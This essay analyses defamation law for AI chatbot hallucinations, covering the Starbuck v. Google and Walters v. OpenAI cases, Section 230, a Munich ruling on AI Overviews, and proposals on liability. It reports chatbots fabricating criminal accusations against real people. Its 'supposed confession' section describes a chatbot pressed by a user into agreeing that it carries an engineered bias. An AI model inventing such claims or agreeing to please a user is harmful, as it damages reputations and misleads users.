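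On July 31 and August 12, 2025, Starbuck also sent letters to Google, which its legal department received. He is suing over 22 outputs dated between August 14 and October 17 of that year. They included false claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Some referred to an ex-wife who does not exist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard, but Google had retired that name long before these outputs appeared.

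Starbuck filed his complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), in Delaware on October 22, 2025, accusing Google of spreading "radioactive lies" about him. Google asked Adams to dismiss it. It did not claim that the outputs were true, and for the purposes of the motion it accepted that AI output can be defamatory. It made three arguments:

- **Publication.** Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances, and Google's warnings meant that no reasonable person would have relied on them.
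- **Actual malice.** The warnings also counted against actual malice, the complaints on X concerned Bard, and Starbuck had not disclosed what his letters said.
- **Damages.** Tennessee law applied and does not presume damages, and Starbuck had not shown how the outputs harmed him.

Adams rejected all three on July 24, 2026. On publication, she relied partly on Starbuck's statement that two people had approached him about what they had read. On damages, she held that his account of emotional distress, including his fear of an attack on his family, was enough even under Tennessee law. She declined to consider the warnings because she had no evidence of their wording or of which users saw them. Cason had evidence on both points when she ruled for OpenAI.

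Adams found that the letters might help Starbuck show actual malice. It was possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for Gemini's output, and that those people did nothing. Google objected that he had written to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams replied that managing an AI system is a team effort and that she could not yet rule out that the legal department was part of the team.

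This reasoning is generous to Starbuck, as Delaware's rules require. A plaintiff there survives a motion to dismiss if success is possible, an easier test than federal courts apply. At trial, Starbuck would have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams did not find that Google had defamed him, and she wrote that she took no position on whether his claims were viable. Surviving the motion gives him access to Google's documents and witnesses, but that evidence may defeat his case, as it did Walters's.

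The letters may help Starbuck less than they seem to, because Calvert's exception requires notice of a specific falsehood, and Adams had not seen the letters. If they were about the Capitol riot claim, they would support Starbuck's case over the later outputs that repeated it. They would give much less support to his case over the shooting story, unless Google's AI had already produced that story by August. Starbuck could argue that after so many complaints Google must have known that anything damaging its AI produced about him was probably false. That argument would extend the exception from a specific falsehood to a specific person, and no court has yet decided whether it reaches that far.

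### The chatbot's supposed confession

Starbuck's other argument for actual malice is much stranger. He alleges that Google's AI, when probed, admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage the reputations of people whom Google executives disagree with politically. If that were true, Google would have defamed him on purpose. Brown's point does not directly defeat this theory, because it uses the chatbot's output as evidence of what people at Google were thinking and doesn't require the chatbot itself to have a guilty mind.

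Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the statement. Adams held that she could not assume this, because at this stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favor. She thought it possible that an AI system "whose exact capabilities is not yet universally understood" could examine its own design, recognize that Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not disregard it before discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. She added that the court could revisit the question once it knew how the statement came about.

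Volokh had called these statements "red herrings" in a Volokh Conspiracy post about the complaint, *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*. He doubted that they were admissions by Google or even evidence of the facts. But he took seriously the allegation that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the falsehoods and let them continue. He wrote that proof of this might establish actual malice, because what matters is the company's knowledge, not the AI's.

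Volokh is right that the confession is worth little as evidence. A chatbot generates text about Google's motives the same way it generates text about a shooting that never happened, and a user who keeps pressing an accusation can often get it to agree. Starbuck's case depends on the claim that Google's AI invents damaging stories and the sources for them, so it would be odd to trust its output when the damaging story helps him. The same objection applies to his claim that the falsehoods about him reached a huge audience, because his figure of 2,843,917 recipients also came from Google's AI.

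Calvert took up the theory on September 16, 2026, in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), a column whose subtitle asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker." AEI's summary of the column repeats Adams's word "sensational" and presents the theory as a way of proving actual malice. In January 2025, Calvert had identified a different way, which depends on what outsiders told the company.

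Discovery should make the chatbot's confession largely irrelevant. If people at Google did build a bias against Starbuck into its AI, there should be traces in the training data, the model's instructions or the engineers' messages, and Starbuck could rely on those. If his lawyers find no such traces, it is hard to see how the confession alone could be clear and convincing evidence.

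## Who publishes a chatbot's falsehood and who should answer for it

A plaintiff can win a libel case only against someone who published the statement. When a newspaper makes an error, the publisher is usually obvious. A hallucination has several possible publishers: the developer that offers the chatbot, the chatbot itself, the user whose prompt produced the output, and a journalist who repeats it. Calvert expects the journalist's newspaper to be the better target for a lawsuit. He says much less about whether the developer is a publisher.

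The chatbot is the easiest defendant to rule out, because it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Jess Miers, a law professor quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, says chatbots "aren't autonomous actors" and that developers control them tightly.

Users don't publish a chatbot's answer by asking a question and reading the reply, but they may become publishers if they pass it on. Marc Fuller, a lawyer writing for the Dallas Bar Association (2026), expects that future plaintiffs may sue whoever wrote the prompts or repeated the output. Riehl mentioned the embezzlement story to his business partner and to Gottlieb, but he was trying to find out whether it was true. A rule that punished him for that would discourage people from checking what chatbots tell them.

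Users who deliberately get around a chatbot's safeguards to produce a libel are more blameworthy, and Miers finds it hard to justify holding the company liable in that situation. Riehl was persistent, but he asked for a summary of a real document.

### OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT published nothing

In its first motion to dismiss Walters's suit, OpenAI (2023) argued that showing the output to Riehl was not publication. Its terms of use described ChatGPT as a tool that helps users create drafts, gave users ownership of the result, and required them to take "ultimate responsibility for the content being published." On this view, Riehl was using software to write something for his own use. OpenAI cited a federal appeals court decision to support its claim that software tools do not publish to their users. Knowing Machines (2024), a research project on AI, quotes the company's description of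 ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool."

The description fits a user who asks a chatbot for a letter accusing his neighbor of theft, since he supplies the accusation and decides whether to send the letter. But Riehl asked what was in a document, and ChatGPT produced an accusation he had never heard. Owning the text afterwards does not make him its source. His promise to take responsibility for what he published is also irrelevant, since he published nothing.

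OpenAI's argument would also protect developers far more than a defense based on warnings or reasonable care. If showing output to a user never counts as publication, a company could keep telling thousands of users, one at a time, that a named person is a murderer, even after that person had proved to the company that the accusation was false.

Google made a narrower and more convincing argument against Starbuck. According to Mind Matters (2025), Google contended that he had no claim over output he had "elicited" himself. Starbuck is not a third party, so he cannot build a case on answers that only he saw. The argument does not cover answers that other people received.

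Cason never explained her view of OpenAI's publication argument. Her January 2024 order gives no reasons, and lack of publication is not among the three grounds for her 2025 decision, as set out on Eric Goldman's blog. When she discussed negligence, she asked what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done, which treats OpenAI as a publisher without explaining why.

Calvert adopts the same wording, writing in his June 2025 column for AEI that OpenAI "acted as a reasonable publisher of information in its position." He does not say what makes it a publisher, and he does not mention OpenAI's contrary argument in either 2025 column. His policy argument requires him to address the question. He approves of the ruling partly because it encourages developers to take care, but a company that publishes nothing has no duty under defamation law to do so.

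### Section 230

A developer that counts as a publisher under state law might still have a federal defense. Section 230, a 1996 statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user defames a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but not Facebook. The dispute over chatbots is whether their output counts as information that someone else provided.

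Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, think it does not protect AI-generated content. They write that the statute does not protect anyone who creates or develops content, "even in part," and that generative AI applications create content by definition. Volokh and Bambauer (2026) reach the same conclusion in a podcast episode on Starbuck's suit.

Those who argue for immunity point out that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it and that it is trained on other people's writing. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes a commentator who called ChatGPT "entirely driven by third-party input." It also notes that two federal trial courts had held search engines immune for their autocomplete suggestions, which are also predictions based on what others have written.

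Many courts decide such disputes by asking whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man sued over Google search results that wrongly suggested he was involved in a case of indecency with a child. Google had only removed spaces and changed the font of text from elsewhere, so it was immune. ChatGPT contributed much more to the claim about Walters. Riehl gave it the web address of a complaint, and the embezzlement accusation appeared in neither.

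The developer has a stronger defense the closer the output is to its sources. A chatbot that accurately quotes a libel from a website looks much like a search engine. In one early suit, a man alleged that Microsoft's Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Every fact in such a summary may come from the web, but the system creates the false statement by combining them. In Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Volokh says that what he counts as the eighth and ninth such suits in American courts allege mischaracterization rather than outright hallucination, so how closely an output follows its sources is likely to matter.

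The argument against immunity is much stronger for pure hallucinations. Immunity makes sense for Facebook partly because the victim can still sue the user who wrote the post. Reason quotes Volokh's warning that immunity for a chatbot's libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone." Treating the chatbot as a separate speaker would have the same result.

OpenAI did not raise Section 230 in its 2023 motion, and Google did not include it among the three arguments it made to Adams. Calvert does not mention the statute in either 2025 column.

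### The Munich ruling

A German court has addressed whether AI output counts as the provider's own statement. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I temporarily barred Google from repeating most of the statements in its AI Overviews about two related publishing companies. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam." The Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes.

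The court in LG München I (2026) held that the Overviews were Google's own statements because they organized and reworded the material and, above all, contained claims found on none of the linked pages. According to PPC Land (2026), the first article cited did not mention the publishers. The AI had apparently confused them with other companies.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court replied that users' ability to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that the feature would be much less useful if they had to check every link. Walters had argued much the same about ChatGPT as a research tool, though the Munich court also relied on the Overviews' lack of any warning that they might be unreliable.

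The ruling helps rebut the claim that AI output is just other people's information, but it does not show that Google would lose a similar case in the United States. The publishers sought an injunction rather than damages, and German law allows injunctions without proof of fault. The court therefore did not have to consider the issues on which Cason ruled for OpenAI. Google also had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, whereas American plaintiffs usually have to prove that such claims are false.

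German law isn't settled either. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a "convergence" among courts in Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The Berlin judges thought users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites. That is less plausible when those websites don't contain the claim. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that Google will appeal the Munich decision.

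### A newspaper that prints the falsehood

Calvert opens his June column with the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT a question and gets a libelous answer, which her newspaper prints in an article. He thinks the victim would have little chance of winning a suit against the chatbot's maker and a better chance against the newspaper.

Suppose the victim is a building contractor and a private figure. The chatbot generates a false claim that he was convicted of bribery, the newspaper prints it, and he loses a large contract. Unlike Walters, he can prove damages. If he sues the developer, it will reply that it took reasonable care to prevent errors and that a journalist who had seen its warnings could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. It will also blame the loss on the newspaper's decision to print. The contractor would then have to persuade the court that the developer should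 have expected a journalist to repeat the output.

His case against the newspaper is simpler. Its readers saw a plain statement that he was a criminal, without the chatbot's warnings. The newspaper clearly published the statement, and under the republication rule, attributing it to ChatGPT would not help the newspaper much. He needs to prove only negligence, and the warnings, which helped the developer's defense, support his claim here because they gave the journalist reason to check.

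Calvert's prediction therefore seems right. The result also makes some sense, because the journalist could have prevented the harm with a phone call, as Riehl did. But her conduct complicates the developer's defense. She printed the output because she took it as fact, which is some evidence that users do. The developer has to argue that she was unreasonable, which gets harder as more people make the same mistake.

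Calvert's rule may also be costly for news organizations that did nothing wrong. Fuller, writing for the Dallas Bar Association, notes that disputes over negligence and actual malice often require expensive exchanges of evidence, so even a successful defense can be a financial burden. He adds that courts have not yet decided what either standard requires of someone who repeats a hallucination.

### Whether relying on a chatbot is reckless

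Calvert is more certain than Fuller. He writes that journalists who depend on generative AI would be acting "negligently and recklessly," because the technology cannot be trusted to produce facts. He is mostly right about negligence, because a journalist who prints a serious accusation with no source except a chatbot has skipped a basic step of her job.

In libel law, recklessness is a form of actual malice. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about the truth of what it published, though a court may infer those doubts if there were obvious reasons to distrust the source.

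Fuller cites a Stanford study in which specialized legal AI tools gave false output almost 20% of the time. That error rate is far too high for a newspaper to print their answers unchecked, but a journalist who knew only the error rate would still expect any given answer to be true.

Calvert's claim also conflicts with the ruling he praises. Cason held that OpenAI's general awareness of hallucinations was not actual malice. If so, a journalist's general awareness of them cannot be actual malice either. Unlike OpenAI, the journalist knows which statement she is about to print, so it is easier to call her negligent. She would be reckless if something about the statement gave her serious doubts, such as a reply that the chatbot could not open the document.

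Suppose the journalist calls the courthouse, and a clerk confirms a bribery conviction that belongs to another man with the same name. Her error began with a chatbot, but she relied on the clerk, so a court would probably not find her negligent, let alone reckless. Calvert would presumably agree, since he wants journalists to "independently verify facts" with better sources, but his sentence about recklessness has no exception for a journalist who checked. Checking with a second chatbot would be a weaker defense, because it might repeat the first one's mistake.

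### From January to June 2025

In January 2025, Calvert doubted that protecting OpenAI was good policy. He wrote that a business that escapes liability for defamation has no incentive to make its product less likely to harm reputations. He also asked whether the actual malice standard, then about 60 years old, should be "tweaked" for such technology. Cason's ruling, he wrote, would affect how important these questions became.

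By June, Calvert thought the developer would probably win and the newspaper might lose. He called this outcome "sound public policy" because it would reward companies for warning users and reducing errors, and journalists for verifying what they print. He did not mention his earlier worry or return to the question about actual malice.

What happened in between helps explain the change. In January, Calvert was responding to OpenAI's brief and focused on two of its arguments, that it had warned users and that no employee knew about the output. A company could win on both without making its chatbot any more accurate. Cason later also found that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce hallucinations, so a company that had made no such effort might not get the same result on negligence.

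But this answers the January worry only if care still matters under the other grounds of her ruling. If warnings alone defeat a claim, a developer wins however little it has done about accuracy, so the incentive to warn, which Calvert welcomes, can weaken the incentive to improve. Public figures have to prove actual malice, which careless development does not establish. The pressure to reduce errors therefore comes mainly from private plaintiffs whose claims survive despite the warnings.

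Developers also have a commercial reason to improve their products, since users want correct answers, and this probably matters more than one trial court's ruling. But the people a chatbot defames are often not its customers, and a company can satisfy most users while its system still invents accusations against people few of them ask about. Calvert recognized this in January, when he called the damage "negative reputational externalities," meaning harm to outsiders.

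Journalists do have that incentive, but little of it comes from Cason's ruling. Newspapers were already liable for repeating other people's libels, and her case did not involve anything a journalist had published.

### When nobody repeats the falsehood

Calvert's example favors his policy because the victim can still sue the newspaper. Wolf River Electric, which is seeking more than $100 million from Google according to Quinn Emanuel, has no such alternative. It cannot sue the websites that the AI Overview cited because, by the company's own account, they never made the claim. The customers who searched for an installer and then went elsewhere published nothing. If Google is not liable, Wolf River bears the loss.

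The Munich court saw the same problem in LG München I. It reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious ones would lack adequate protection, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the statements. The court ordered Google to stop. Such an order would be harder to get in the United States, where courts are reluctant to restrain speech before a trial.

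Under American law, a newspaper that takes reasonable care and still publishes a falsehood does not have to compensate a private person harmed by it, and a developer could fairly ask for the same treatment. A rule that also protects careless developers from liability because they displayed a warning is much harder to defend. Calvert's reasons for approving of the ruling do not apply to such a case, since there is no journalist to encourage and nobody else to sue.

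### Lidsky and Daves's alternative

Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, explain more fully what developers should do in return for protection. They argue that hallucinations are inevitable and sometimes even desirable, so defamation law should leave some "breathing space" for them. Developers would have to warn users how common and risky hallucinations are, and keep search records for a limited time. Those that complied would count as distributors, like bookstores and libraries, which are traditionally liable only if they know or have reason to know that something they distribute is defamatory.

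Calvert also values warnings, but Lidsky and Daves ask for more than a one-line disclaimer under a text box. To warn users how common hallucinations are, a developer has to measure them, and the actual malice standard gives it some reason not to. Records of users' conversations with a chatbot would help plaintiffs prove who saw a false statement. Starbuck, for example, had to rely on an audience figure generated by Google's AI. The records would also contain users' private questions, which is a good reason to limit how long companies keep them, but a victim who learned of a falsehood after the records were deleted would lose the evidence.

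Lidsky and Daves largely agree with Calvert about users who spread hallucinations. They would treat users who do so negligently like incompetent or unscrupulous journalists who pass on a libel from an unreliable source. Because this applies only to negligent users, it could excuse the journalist whom the courthouse clerk misled.

The comparison with bookstores is the weakest part of the proposal. Someone defamed by a book can usually still sue its author if the bookstore is protected, but a hallucination has no other author to sue. Distributor status could also be worse for private victims than Cason's approach. A developer that had complied with its duties would often have no reason to know of a particular falsehood until someone complained, even if a better design would have prevented it.

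Distributor status works better after a complaint, when the developer has reason to know about the falsehood. In Popular Science's 2023 article *Radio host sues ChatGPT developer over allegedly libelous claims*, Lidsky suggested that the law might protect companies that correct false accusations as soon as they learn of them. That would give people a quick way to stop a falsehood from spreading and give developers a reason to act on complaints. It would not compensate a business for customers lost before the business knew what the chatbot had told them.
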